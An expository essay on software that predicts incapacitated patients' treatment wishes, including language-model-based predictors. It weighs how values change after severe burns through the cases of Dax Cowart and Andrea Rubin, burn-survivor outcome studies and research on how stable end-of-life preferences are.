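# Patient preference predictors and values that change after a serious injury

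## The decision, the predictor and the four situations in which values may have changed

A patient preference predictor is software that estimates which treatment a patient would choose when the patient can no longer choose. Bioethicists proposed it mainly for people who become incapacitated without leaving usable instructions. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked the ability to decide at the time of a key medical decision. All such predictors draw on what the patient, or people like the patient, said in the past. A person who lives through a serious injury may come to care about different things, so those earlier statements may reflect their current values less well. This raises the questions of what the software should then estimate and whether anyone is still bound by the earlier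 statements.

### An invented patient

In a hypothetical case, a climber in her thirties has told friends for years that she would rather die than live disfigured and dependent on others. She has written the same thing in emails and in a blog post about an injured climbing partner. Then a stove explodes in her van and burns most of her body, including her face and hands. She will probably survive with skin grafts and weeks on a ventilator, but she will have heavy scars and need help with washing and eating, perhaps for a long time. Her doctors need to know whether to continue treatment.

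If she has capacity, the decision is hers. Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular treatment decision at the time it must be made, so she may have it in the morning and lose it under sedation in the afternoon.

If the patient lacks capacity, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for her. The surrogate can use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided with capacity, or the best interests standard, which means doing what is best for her, with her wishes as one consideration. She might also have left an advance directive, a statement she made while she had capacity about which treatments to give or withhold once she loses it.

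Funer and Hempeler set out the usual order in which these apply. Wishes that the patient expressed in advance come first, ideally in a directive or in a planning conversation with professionals. If there are none, the surrogate works out the patient's presumed wishes from her values, past choices and remarks. The patient's best interests come last, and are used when nobody knows enough about her to do this. The order rests partly on a point they take from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, that writing a directive is making a decision, whereas a remark to a friend is only evidence of what someone would decide. The climber never wrote a directive, so on this account her remarks, though vivid and consistent, count only as evidence.

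Surrogates do not always follow the order. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on a guess about her choice.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* distinguishes two parts of substituted judgment. The first is the factual question of what the patient would have decided in her current circumstances if she had had the capacity to decide. The second is the moral claim that the right decision is the one she would have made. An injury that changes values complicates both. In the climber's case, the factual question has at least two readings. It could be about the woman as she was last week, suddenly informed that she is in a burns unit, or about a woman who has already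 lived with the burns for a year. These two might answer differently, and the wording of the standard does not specify which of them is meant.

### How often surrogates guess right

The usual figure for surrogates' accuracy is 68%, from a systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*. The review pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 hypothetical scenarios. In these studies the patient said whether he or she would want a treatment such as resuscitation in an imagined condition, and the surrogate separately tried to predict the patient's answer. In one scenario, the patient had been in a coma on a breathing machine for months after a major stroke, and the question was whether doctors should try to revive the patient if the heart stopped. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen were no more accurate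 than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy.

So the 68% measures agreement about an imagined condition, and the person whose answer is treated as correct has capacity when giving it. Researchers use this method because nobody can find out what an incapacitated patient wants at the time, as the same three authors explain in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). Suppose the climber's sister believes that the climber would refuse treatment today but be glad of it in two years. If the sister answered that the climber would want treatment because she would later be glad of it, a study of this kind would score that answer as wrong, even if the climber did later become glad of it.

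Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, puts the reliability of people's own preferences for future medical decisions at 60% to 80%. If patients' own preferences are only that consistent, surrogates' 68% accuracy may already be close to the best anyone could achieve.

### The P3: what similar people would want

In their 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a computer could match surrogates at predicting what a patient would want, without personal knowledge of the patient. In their example, a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia. The clinician enters his condition and characteristics, and the program uses what similar people have said they would want in similar circumstances to estimate how likely he is to want antibiotics. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would decline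 antibiotics in advanced Alzheimer's disease, Shalowitz and colleagues would take that as strong evidence that he would too.

No database of that kind existed, so they tested something much cruder. From published surveys they built a single rule for all Americans. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of reaching a state in which they can reason, remember and communicate, and decline it otherwise. They then applied the rule to the scenarios in the surrogate studies for which they had enough data. It matched the patients' answers in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates matched them in 78.4%. They suspect that these scenarios were easier than average, which would explain why both figures exceed 68%. The test was loose because many scenarios gave no probabilities. For those, they predicted refusal if the description was bleak and consent if it was hopeful.

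The rule favours treatment for the climber because her burns leave her a good chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. It does not take into account fifteen years of remarks about disfigurement. The paper acknowledges a gap of this sort, noting that people may accept treatment at almost any odds of a full recovery, yet insist on better odds when the outcome includes a serious disability such as paralysed legs.

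The bioethicists Rid and Wendler (2014) formally proposed the Patient Preference Predictor, or P3, in *Use of a patient preference predictor to help make medical decisions*. They argued that current practice often fails to give patients the treatment they would have preferred and puts surrogates under significant stress. A companion paper, *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (2014), examined whether anyone could build the tool.

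1. A large and representative sample of people answer a survey. They give their age, gender, education, religion and so on, along with some general attitudes and relevant personal experiences, and say which treatments they would want in a range of hypothetical situations.
2. A statistical model learns which characteristics go with which preferences.
3. For an incapacitated patient, the clinician enters her characteristics and her medical situation.
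4. The model returns the probability that she would want a given treatment.

Rid and Wendler left open how much weight a predictor's result should have. According to Funer and Hempeler's summary, it could be material for discussion, a weak default that a surrogate may overrule by objecting, or a strong default that can be overruled only for compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values.

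### The P4: what this patient's own words suggest

Critics of the P3, including the philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin, objected that correctly predicting someone's choice is not enough to respect their autonomy. On the stronger form of this view, a decision made for the climber should draw on the reasons she considered or would have considered, and these are unlikely to include the fact that most women of her age and education would accept the grafts.

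The P4, or Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, is a reply to that objection. Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed it in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Earlier, in 2018, Lamanna and Byrne had sketched an "autonomy algorithm" that would mine health records and social media, though mostly across whole populations. The P4 is instead built around a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, which developers fine-tune on one person's material. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular collection of text so that its output takes on features of that text.

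The material could include health records, answers to medical questionnaires, emails, blog posts, social media activity and purchasing histories. Developers could give medically relevant text more influence by training the model on it more times. The P4 would use this material to estimate which treatments the patient would want, how she would want others to make the decision, including how much to involve her family, and how strong and how certain these preferences are. The P4 would normally advise a surrogate, who would keep the legal authority to decide.

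When they published, Earp and colleagues said they expected the P4 to be more accurate than the P3, since it could also serve people whose preferences are unusual for their group. They also expected it to cover more situations, because it would infer the general structure of someone's preferences from everything she has written, whereas a P3 works best on the cases in its survey. By early 2026 the group had still not finished a prototype of its own design, although other researchers had tested a related one.

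The two designs would probably give different results for the climber, even with both working as intended. The simple population rule favours treatment, while a P4 trained on her emails and blog post would most likely predict that she would refuse it.

### Whose preferences, and which self

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group, is clearer about what a P4 should estimate. It says the tool should supply the treatment-relevant preferences or values that patients most likely held or endorsed "when they were last autonomous". This is the standard aim of substituted judgment, and it seems the natural one for someone who falls into a coma with settled views. It is harder to say whether it is the right target after an injury that changes the patient's values.

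The clinical ethicist Bryanna Moore has described that difficulty with the P4 as a problem of "then self, now self". The person who made the statements and the person who will live with the result may want different things. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* draws a related distinction between predicting a patient's preferences about a future state of health and predicting the preferences of the future person. The climber's emails bear directly on the former. They gave her opinions about life after a disfiguring injury, but she had never had such an injury when she wrote them.

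The 2024 proposal makes some allowance for change. Under it, developers should leave out any data that a person has asked them to exclude, such as decade-old posts that no longer reflect her values. But this protects only a patient who noticed the change and said so while she still could.

It also matters whether her preferences or her values have changed. Here, a preference is for or against a particular treatment, such as these grafts or this ventilator. A value is something that makes life worth living for her, such as moving freely in the mountains or owing nothing to anyone. Her old remark combines both with a prediction. She values independence, predicts that severe burns would end it for good, and concludes that she would rather die. If a surgeon could show her that most of her hand function will return, that might correct a factual mistake and reverse her preference while her values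 stayed the same. Her values would have changed only if she remained dependent and found that she minded it less than she had expected, or that other things had come to matter more.

The P4's designers recognise both points. In a note to the 2024 proposal, they concede that people will have written at least some of the training text without accurate or current medical information, and they suggest giving more weight to questionnaires that supply it. Schwan, one of their critics, asked whether the tool should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one most consistent with her fundamental commitments. Earp and colleagues side with Schwan in choosing the commitments. They give the example of a patient with a morbid fear of needles who always refused intravenous drugs, and argue that doctors should not withhold such drugs from him now merely because the fear would have stopped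 him from consenting. This answer covers a passing fear that interferes with a person's values, but the climber's problem may lie in the values themselves.

### Four ways her case could go

In situation A, the climber has capacity now. She is awake, understands what the grafts involve and what happens without them, and accepts or refuses them, so nobody needs a predictor to infer her choice. The open questions are how much weight her doctors should give to the chance that she will see things differently after a year, and whether they may press her to wait.

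Rid, Wendler and Earp designed their tools for situation B. The patient lost capacity at the injury and has been sedated ever since, so only her earlier statements exist. It is odd to say that her values have changed, because she has not been awake since the injury. Any change would come later and would depend on treatment that her statements seem to rule out. If the doctors follow the emails, nobody will learn whether she would have changed her mind.

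In situation C, the climber is treated and regains capacity. She spends two years learning to live with her scars and with a carer who comes in the mornings, and tells her friends that she was wrong about what she could bear. Then a severe infection leaves her unconscious, and the question of a ventilator arises again. She has now made two conflicting sets of statements while competent. She was "last autonomous" after the injury, so the P4's stated aim points to her later values. But her archive could still favour the earlier ones, because it could hold fifteen years of the old view and two of the new. Earp and colleagues mention recovery for a different reason, which is that it makes predictions harder to check. What a recovered patient says may differ from what she would have said before she lost capacity. They add that after some transformative experiences, one may even doubt that she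 is the same person.

In situation D, she lacks capacity but expresses wishes. Suppose smoke and lack of oxygen have damaged her brain. She cannot follow an explanation of the surgery, yet she asks for her sister, enjoys music, fights the dressing changes and says on most days that she does not want to die. The P4's designers hold that clinicians should certainly ask about such current attitudes, which may be clues to what the patient wanted when she had capacity, or may deserve consideration in their own right. Her statement that she does not want to die is weak evidence of her earlier preferences, because she wrote the contrary in emails for years. It may still deserve consideration as a current wish, because she is the only person who will undergo whatever the others decide.

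## Severe burns: what patients wanted at first and what they said later

Dax Cowart, the best-known burns patient in medical ethics, spent months asking his doctors to let him die, but they treated him anyway. Two psychiatrists judged that he had capacity, so his case belongs to situation A, in which nobody needs a predictor. His case is still useful because he lived for another 45 years and often spoke publicly about the decision to treat him, so his views are on record both during treatment and long after it.

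### Dax Cowart's refusal and his later life

In July 1973 Cowart was 25. He had captained his high-school football team, flown for the Air Force and ridden in rodeos, and he hoped to become a commercial pilot. Gerrek (2018) recounts in *Getting Past Dax* that Cowart's father had unknowingly parked over a leaking propane pipe, and that a spark set off an explosion when the two men tried to start the car. The explosion killed his father and burned 65% of Cowart's body, most deeply on his face, ears and hands. He lost his sight and most of his fingers. He asked the first man to reach him, a farmer, for a gun. According to *Ethics Case 2.4* (2025), a university teaching case, he then refused all treatment in the ambulance, and the burn team began treating him on arrival despite his objections.

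Treatment lasted 14 months, six in hospital and eight in a rehabilitation facility. Staff bathed his wounds in cleansing solutions, removed dead tissue and grafted skin. He compared it to being skinned alive. He repeatedly asked them to stop, but his mother had consented and they continued.

In a 1996 public conversation with the legal scholar Robert Burt, published as *Confronting Death* (1998), Cowart said he had tried to reach a lawyer but staff would not let him use the ward's telephone. By his account, nearly a year passed before the hospital called in a psychiatrist, Dr White, hoping he would declare Cowart incompetent. White found him competent and contacted a lawyer for him. The lawyer visited once, and Cowart never heard from him again.

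After his discharge, Cowart tried to kill himself twice, and he slept so poorly that he could barely function at law school. White helped him to sleep in 1980, and Cowart said his life began to improve then. He took his law degree in 1986, practised law and later married another lawyer. By 1996 he was writing poetry, had learned some karate and had climbed a 50-foot utility pole on a safety line. He told the audience that he was happier than most people. He died in 2019, having argued for most of his life that his doctors should have respected his refusal.

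### What changed and what stayed the same

Cowart's circumstances, his satisfaction with life, and his forecast of what a disabled life would be like all clearly changed. In an interview White filmed in 1974, Cowart said he did not want to go on "as a blind and a cripple", though he might feel differently if he could walk and do other things normally. His mother remembered him predicting that he would be selling pencils on a street corner. He did walk again, and in 1996 he freely admitted he had been wrong about his future quality of life.

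It is less clear that his values changed. He had flown planes and ridden in rodeos before his injury, and afterward he took up karate and climbed poles, so he seems to have kept his love of physical activity. If so, his case mostly shows a mistaken prediction, like the climber's belief that severe burns would end her independence for good.

His judgement of the decision stayed the same. He said that several times a year he asked himself whether, knowing how his life had turned out, he would still want the freedom to refuse treatment and die, and that the answer was always yes. When an audience member asked if he was grateful that the doctors had fought his request, he said he was grateful only that they had believed they were acting in his interest.

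Cowart's account of his reasons changed. The 1974 passage that Burt read aloud is about blindness and disability. In 1996 Cowart said that pain had been the overriding reason and quality of life "a distant second". He may have had both reasons all along, or his memory of how much each mattered may have changed over two decades. An episode from the burn ward supports the importance of pain. He had refused surgery on his fingers because earlier operations had hurt so much, but he agreed once the ward's director promised to keep him out of pain as far as was safe.

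How well an old refusal predicts a patient's later choice depends on the reason for it. If Cowart refused treatment in 1973 mainly because of pain, his refusal is weak evidence of what he would choose on a ward that controlled pain well. Better painkillers would not change his choice if his main reason was blindness. Cowart himself thought that he might have been persuaded to accept treatment if he had been free of pain and had much better professional support. The climber's emails also leave open how much the pain of treatment would matter to her, because they are about living disfigured and dependent, and she had no reason to mention dressing changes.

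Cowart's case shows that a patient can be glad to be alive and still disapprove of the treatment that saved him. Even if software had correctly predicted his later happiness, it would have been a mistake to infer that he would endorse what his doctors did. The case cannot show how well statements made before an injury predict choices made after it, because the published accounts of his wishes begin with the explosion. The finding that he had capacity also does not cover the whole period, since White examined him long after the ambulance ride and nobody seems to have assessed him during it.

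### Andrea Rubin, whose friends predicted that she would refuse

Gerrek compares Cowart with Andrea Rubin, whose situation was much closer to the one predictors are meant for. In 2014 Rubin, a 49-year-old health insurance saleswoman, got her car stuck while turning in a parking lot. As she tried to free it, a spark set it on fire, and she passed out from carbon monoxide. The fire burned 58% of her body. She lost her lower right arm and part of the vision in one eye, and her hair will never grow back.

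Doctors kept her sedated for about two months, while her friends repeatedly pleaded with them to let her die. Her friends insisted that she would not want to live this way and would refuse treatment if she could speak. Her father, who was her legal surrogate, followed the burn team's advice and consented to treatment. She spent three months in hospital and two in rehabilitation.

Rubin later said that her friends had been right that she would have refused, but that her father had been right to consent and the team would have been wrong to do what her friends asked. There seems to be no published test of a preference predictor on burns patients, and her case is about the closest the burns literature has to one. A P4 trained on her messages might well have agreed with her friends. If so, Rubin would now say that its prediction was correct, but she would be glad that her father had not followed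 it.

When she agrees with her friends, she is still reconstructing what she would have wanted, since nobody could ask her at the time. She never refused treatment once the sedation lifted, which is some evidence against their prediction, but it is weak because she had already slept through two months of treatment and believes she lacked capacity for many weeks after waking.

Rubin and Cowart had similar injuries and came to opposite conclusions, but their treatment differed. Rubin found dressing changes excruciating, yet she thought the nurses were doing all they could. They gave her painkillers, played her favourite music and sang with her, and she came to think of the burn team as family. Cowart thought his doctors could have done much more about his pain. The contrast may therefore reflect forty years of change on burn wards as much as any difference in what the two patients valued.

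### Whether a newly burned patient can make the choice

The climber might be awake for a while before anyone sedates her, and she could say then what treatment she wants. A burn centre in Los Angeles once made it a practice to let patients decide at that stage. TIME's *Choosing Death* opens with a woman who had burns over 95% of her body and asked whether she was going to die. The doctor replied that he could not predict the future, but that survival in cases like hers was unprecedented. He offered her a choice between ordinary care and maximum effort with life-prolonging machines. She chose ordinary care, which meant mainly painkillers and fluids, and died within hours.

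We can learn little from the burn patient's choice about how people weigh death against disability, because no one with injuries like hers had ever survived. The climber's doctors expect her to survive, so if she refused treatment, she would be giving up a life she would probably have had.

Sharon Imbus and Bruce Zawacki, a nurse and a doctor at the Los Angeles centre, wrote in the 1980s that patients often have a calm, lucid period just after the injury, and that doctors should obtain informed consent then if they can. Teven and Gottlieb (2018), in *The Four-Quadrant Approach to Ethical Issues in Burn Care*, report that other clinicians and some survivors disagree. At their own centre in Chicago, Teven and Gottlieb found patients and families unlikely to make properly informed decisions so early. Their team makes the emergency decisions while explaining the situation, and involves the patient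 as soon as she can take part.

Survivors who have spoken about this mostly doubt that patients can make an informed decision soon after a severe burn. Gerrek quotes a study by Brewster and colleagues, who interviewed people two to nine years after flame injuries covering 61% of the body on average. All of them thought informed consent had been unrealistic at the time of the injury, and none thought withdrawing support would have been right for them. Two thought the decision belonged to the patient, but wanted doctors to argue against withdrawing support. Gerrek, Lambrix and colleagues later interviewed five of the twenty people they had identified with burns over at least 30% of the body for *Medical Decision Making in the Burn Unit* (2022). All five said they struggled to make informed decisions for weeks or even months and relied on the burn team to lead them.

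If these survivors are right, a burned patient who is awake and talking may be closer to situation D than to situation A. But doctors could easily use the same claim to disregard any refusal they dislike. Burt wanted doctors to challenge refusals, but he thought it disrespectful to presume that people in severe pain are generally incompetent for a time. He argued that a doctor should instead ask a refusing patient for time, and use it to treat her pain and explore her reasons. He pointed out that Cowart had been proud of his physical prowess and had brought an able-bodied man's ideas about disability into the hospital.

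Cowart was willing to give up some autonomy for a better decision. He thought weeks or even months of discussion might be reasonable for a patient who was not in severe pain, but he would have allowed a day at most for one in pain like his. He also doubted that doctors would let a patient go before the maximum time they had set. So the two men agreed that doctors may press a patient to reconsider, and differed mainly over how long doctors may treat her in the meantime.

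Many refusals on a burn ward are narrower than his. *Mixed Signals* (Goff, Greenway and Huberman, 2025) discusses patients who want to survive but refuse individual treatments because of pain, anxiety or a wish for control. Missing a week of therapy sessions can seriously set back recovery, though missing one may matter little. If the climber said "no more" during a dressing change, her doctors would need to know whether she was refusing that dressing change or saying she wanted to die. A predictor that treated every such remark as a wish to die would be wrong about patients who wanted to live.

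### Whether later gratitude can justify treatment

Rubin's verdict suggests a simple argument for overriding refusals, which is that doctors were right to treat a patient despite her refusal if she recovers and is glad to be alive. In one version, her gladness is evidence that treatment was good for her. In another, which philosophers call subsequent consent, her later approval is a form of retroactive permission.

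Cowart was glad to be alive, so the welfare version applies to him, but he never gave his approval, so subsequent consent cannot justify his treatment. He also argued against the welfare version, saying that to call the doctors right because things turned out well ignores the pain he had to go through. He had known at the time that the pain would end eventually and had not been willing to bear it for that long. He added that freedom has to include the freedom to make wrong choices, so even his mistake about his quality of life did not give anyone else the right to decide for him.

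Another difficulty is timing. Cowart said it took seven years before life became really worth living, so whether the doctors seemed right to treat him might have depended on whether he was asked before or after 1980. It would be strange if the justification for treating him in 1973 depended on whether a psychiatrist cured his insomnia seven years later. A defender can answer that doctors need only have good reason, when they act, to expect the patient to be grateful later. That is more plausible, but it makes the argument depend on how often such patients become grateful.

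Treatment can also produce the gratitude that is supposed to justify it. Rubin grew fond of the burn team during care that she says she would have refused. If people tend to accept whatever they have lived through, many will later approve of the decision to treat them whether or not it was right, so their approval is weak evidence that it was.

This objection has limits, because experience changes people partly by teaching them things. Cowart discovered that a blind man with few fingers could practise law and enjoy his life, and his later opinion of that life deserves more weight than his forecast of it. But he was less able to judge the pain years later. He remarked that the mind mercifully blocks out much of it, and that even he could no longer fully appreciate what a patient on a burn ward was going through. Someone who looks back after ten years compares her present life with pain she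 only partly remembers, so her testimony is better evidence about what life with the injuries is like than about whether the treatment was worth it.

Later opinions come only from patients who survived. If Cowart's doctors had done as he asked, he would have left none. Decisions to stop treatment are common among burns patients who die. *Treatment Decisions in Patients With Potentially Nonsurvivable Burn Injury* draws on a registry of 32,186 patients in Australia and New Zealand, of whom 327 died before discharge. Doctors gave 56 patients palliative care from the start, and began active treatment for another 227 but later withdrew it. Most of these patients had injuries that might have been fatal even with full treatment, so the figures do not measure refusals, but they do show how many people researchers could never interview. Their missing opinions cannot be counted for either side, because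 some might have become as glad as Rubin and others might have agreed with Cowart.

Most of the survivors interviewed seem to have gone along with their treatment. One of the five whom Gerrek and colleagues interviewed said he or she had not wanted to make any decisions and had trusted the team. Approval from someone who never objected shows that the care was acceptable to that person, but not that people treated against their will come to approve of it. Cowart was treated against his will and did not come to approve of it.

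### What follow-up studies measure

If gratitude has to be probable at the time of treatment, long-term studies of burn survivors seem like a good way to find out how probable it is. *Life Satisfaction After Burn Injury* (Hutter, Smolle and colleagues, 2024) reviews 18 of them, covering 15,889 patients, though many of the studies used the same American database and may have counted some people more than once. Follow-up ranged from six months to twenty years. Most of the studies used the Satisfaction With Life Scale, on which people rate their agreement with five statements from 1 to 7, for a maximum score of 35.

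Studies differ on how satisfaction changes after a burn. Yoder and colleagues found that it dipped three to six months after the burn and had returned to its earlier level by 18 months. McAleavey and colleagues found a similar dip and a gradual rise, but no full recovery within two years. Abouzeid and colleagues found that satisfaction fell and was still below its starting level after twenty years. Amtmann and colleagues found that about 60% of survivors kept a healthy level of satisfaction for two years after discharge, while the other 40% started lower and continued to decline.

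Some of this variation has physical causes. Oh and colleagues found that people regained their earlier satisfaction unless their skin remained sensitive to temperature. Support matters too. *Quality of Life in Burn Survivors Post-Discharge*, a 2026 review, suggests that social difficulties may emerge later than physical and psychological ones, as support systems change, though most of the studies it covers surveyed people only once. This fits Cowart's complaint that patients leave well-funded hospitals and then depend on understaffed public agencies.

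So a doctor could not honestly tell the climber that she will almost certainly become happy with her life. Studies that find happier patients usually involve people with smaller injuries. *Life after Burn, Part I* (Hutter, Smolle and Kamolz, 2022) reports a survey of 128 former patients in Graz, Austria, whose burns covered an average of 9.2% of the body. Between 17 and 107 months after their burns, 94.6% of the men and 85.7% of the women reported joy in life. Only a third of eligible patients took part.

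These studies all measure wellbeing rather than values. A survivor's score could return to its old level because she now cares about different things, or because she has recovered enough to do what she always cared about. It could also stay low because she still wants what she wanted before and can no longer have it. A high life satisfaction score also doesn't mean that someone approves of having been treated. Cowart would presumably have scored well in 1996, though he still objected to his treatment.

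A survey in Western Australia comes closer to measuring values. Spronk, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *The Short- and Long-Term Outcome Priorities*, asked adults who had been burned 3 to 36 months earlier how important various recovery outcomes were to them in the first six months and from six months to two years. In the short term, 87.1% rated avoiding wound infection as very important, and 83.9% gave good healing the same rating. The researchers left both items out of the long-term list, which was otherwise almost identical.

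Most of the priorities that appeared on both the short-term and long-term lists changed little. Independence was very important to 67.8% of patients in the short term and 66.2% in the long term, and lifting or moving things was very important to 68.1% and 67.6%. The share who rated walking as very important fell from 74.7% to 66.2%, while the shares for hobbies and returning to work each rose from 53.8% to 62.0%. Among patients with burns over more than 15% of the body, everyone who answered the long-term questions rated returning to work as very important, compared with about half of those with smaller burns.

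This is some evidence of stability, and the climber's independence might matter as much to her in two years as it does now. But only 93 of the 447 people contacted replied, and half of those who replied had burns covering 5% of the body or less. People past the six-month mark rated both periods in one sitting, so their short-term answers relied partly on memory. No one was surveyed before being burned. The survey also asked only what people wanted from recovery, not what makes life worth living or whether they would rather have died.

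The lack of data from before the injury is a problem throughout this research, since nobody knows in advance who will be burned. Eight of the studies in the 2024 review dealt with this by asking patients at discharge how satisfied they had been before the injury. Hutter and colleagues warn that memory could bias these answers in either direction. A patient may decide that her old life was better than she had thought, or that she would rather not go back to it.

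About three weeks after the burn, Boersma-van Dam, Hofland and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Burn Health-Related Quality of Life*, had 117 patients and their partners separately describe the patient's earlier health, including mobility, self-care, pain and mood. Patients and partners gave identical answers around 90% of the time on most of these, but 71.8% of the time on pain. On a scale from 0 to 100, patients rated their earlier overall health about four points above the norm for people of their age and sex. They may have idealised the past, or the burn may have changed their idea of good health, which researchers call response shift.

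The partners' accuracy is somewhat encouraging for surrogates, but knowing that someone could walk and was rarely in pain is much easier than knowing whether she would want to live if she could no longer walk and was often in pain. The climber's emails and blog post are at least relevant to what she would want. She wrote them before the explosion, so the injury cannot have affected them as it may have affected these patients' memories.

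## How often preferences change after illness or injury, and why

Burns researchers can seldom compare what a patient wanted before the injury with what she wanted afterwards. People with cancer, heart failure or the frailty of old age are easier to follow, and researchers have asked thousands of them the same questions about treatment two or more times. Most of these people are much older than the climber and became ill gradually, but their answers give some idea of how often stated wishes change.

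### How stable treatment preferences are

*Stability of end-of-life preferences* (Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that followed people's preferences over time. Only 24 gave enough data to work out how many preferences stayed the same, and in 17 of those, more than 70% did. The reviewers did not combine the results into one estimate because the studies differed too much in their questions, their follow-up intervals and what they counted as stable.

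*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also gives a figure of 70%, for the share of patients' end-of-life preferences that some research finds to be stable. If that figure comes from this review, it is a misreading, because most of the studies in the review found a share above 70%.

The review gives reasons both to trust the climber's emails and to doubt them. Preferences to forgo treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive it, which favors trusting them. But preferences were also more stable among seriously ill people than among older adults who were not, and among people who had done some advance care planning than among those who had not. The climber was healthy when she wrote her emails and had done no such planning. Nine of the 24 studies also looked at changes in health, which had no consistent relationship with changes in preference.

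Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*. They reviewed 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients, and in ten of the studies at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. They counted a patient as having changed if an answer changed even once, and they used the highest figure when a study gave several. Change was also more common in studies that questioned patients more often. Among the 15 studies they rated as good, each extra round of questions was associated with about seven more patients in every hundred changing, though they call this analysis exploratory because it covers so few studies.

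The two reviews disagree partly because they counted different things. Kohut and colleagues noted in the title of a 1997 paper that most preferences do not change, but most people change some of theirs. Suppose a questionnaire covers six treatments, and each answer independently has a 15% chance of changing by the next interview. Then 85% of preferences would stay the same, but 62% of people would change at least one. Real answers are not independent, so the contrast would be smaller, but someone could still use the same data to call preferences either stable or unstable.

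High agreement can also be misleading. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 86% of 85 older people in Granada, Spain, kept the same preferences over 18 months. *National end of life treatment preferences are stable over time* reports the same level of agreement between 2012 and 2018 among older Americans who imagined being severely disabled at the end of life. But if nine people in ten refuse treatment each time, 82% of answers will match even if people's first and second answers are unrelated. A figure like 86% is therefore hard to judge without knowing how evenly the answers were divided.

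Jabbarian and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* because their 104 patients were almost evenly divided at the start, with 53% preferring life-prolonging care and 47% preferring comfort care. A month later, 81% gave the same answer, well above the half or so expected by chance. Still, 32% changed their preference at least once within three months, and they did not consistently move towards either kind of care.

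The climber said that she would rather die than live in a certain condition, which is more extreme than preferring comfort care. Lockhart, Ditto, Danks and colleagues (2001) studied judgements of this kind by asking 50 older people to rate seven states, including coma, blindness and confinement to bed, and asking them again 5 to 16 months later. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* summarises their results. For four of the five most severe states, between a quarter and a third of those who had first rated the state worse than death later rated it better than death.

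These participants were imagining the states on both occasions, so they had not learned anything from living in them. Some of the change is probably statistical, because a person who starts at the bad end of a scale can only move towards the good end. If they had had an accident between the two occasions, a researcher might easily have attributed all of the change to the accident. The climber might also have softened her view by now even if her stove had never exploded.

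### Frail older people after an acute illness

Murali and colleagues excluded studies of acute illness, but Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020) studied something closer to a sudden injury in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*. They recruited frail people aged 65 or over in South London after an acute illness that had put them in hospital or led to at least two urgent care visits within six months. Of 192 eligible people, 90 agreed to take part and 82, with a median age of 84, answered the first questionnaire. The researchers repeated it after 12 and 24 weeks, and 64 people completed the study.

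Each time, participants rated six aims from 0 to 4: living longer, having a better quality of life, staying independent, being comfortable, supporting those close to them and staying out of hospital. The researchers called a rating stable if it moved by no more than one point. Ratings for independence and comfort were each stable for 86% of participants, and those for three of the other aims for 80% to 82%. Ratings for living longer were stable for only 61%. Fourteen people came to rate it clearly higher at some point, and 13 clearly lower.

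The least stable aim was the one that matters most when a doctor asks whether to continue life support. It also changed in both directions about equally, which is evidence against assuming that people who survive a crisis will generally want more treatment than before.

The researchers also asked participants which aim was most important, and 82% changed their answer at least once. People who care about several things may rank a different one first on different days without caring much less about any of them. Etkind and colleagues therefore suggest that clinicians ask patients what is important to them, rather than what is most important, unless they want to detect small changes.

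Among the 17 participants interviewed, preferences that matched deeper values tended to last, and a bad hospital stay strengthened the wish to avoid another. Preferences usually changed because participants had realised something about their health. One woman in her early eighties lowered her rating of independence from 4 to 2 after recognising that she could not cope alone. A man in his nineties gave less importance to supporting those close to him after his wife died.

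Neither example is clearly a change of values. The woman may have wanted independence as much as ever but seen no point in asking for it, and the man had lost the person he most wanted to support.

The study cannot show how the illness affected anyone's preferences, because the first questionnaire came after it. If a week in intensive care had changed what someone wanted, the researchers would have recorded the new wishes as the baseline. Also, no one had checked how much a person's answers to these questions vary from one occasion to the next when the person has not changed.

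### How outsiders and patients rate life with a disability

Other studies compare people who have a condition with people who only imagine it. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2005) write in *Considering Adaptation in Preference Elicitations* that patients usually rate life with their own chronic condition higher than the public does. To examine the public's ratings, they asked 1,117 American internet users to value life with paraplegia, a below-the-knee amputation, a colostomy or severe pain.

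Researchers use two standard methods to measure how people value life with a health condition. In a time trade-off, a person says how many years in full health would be worth as much as a longer period with the condition. In a standard gamble, the person says what risk of death they would accept for a chance of a complete cure. Both methods produce a score on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0.

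Paraplegia scored 0.73 on average, a colostomy 0.74, severe pain 0.79 and the amputation 0.84. A score of 0.73 means that a person values ten years with paraplegia about as much as 7.3 years in full health, or would accept about a 27% risk of death for a cure. So the average outsider thought paraplegia was bad but much better than death. The survey did not include burns. But someone who says she would rather die than be disfigured and dependent is rating that life below zero, and few of these respondents can have rated paraplegia that low.

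In the Harvard Gazette interview *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?*, Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, says that a year after some devastating injuries, including severe spinal cord injuries, people report a better quality of life than before. She gives no figures. The follow-up studies of burn survivors had more mixed results.

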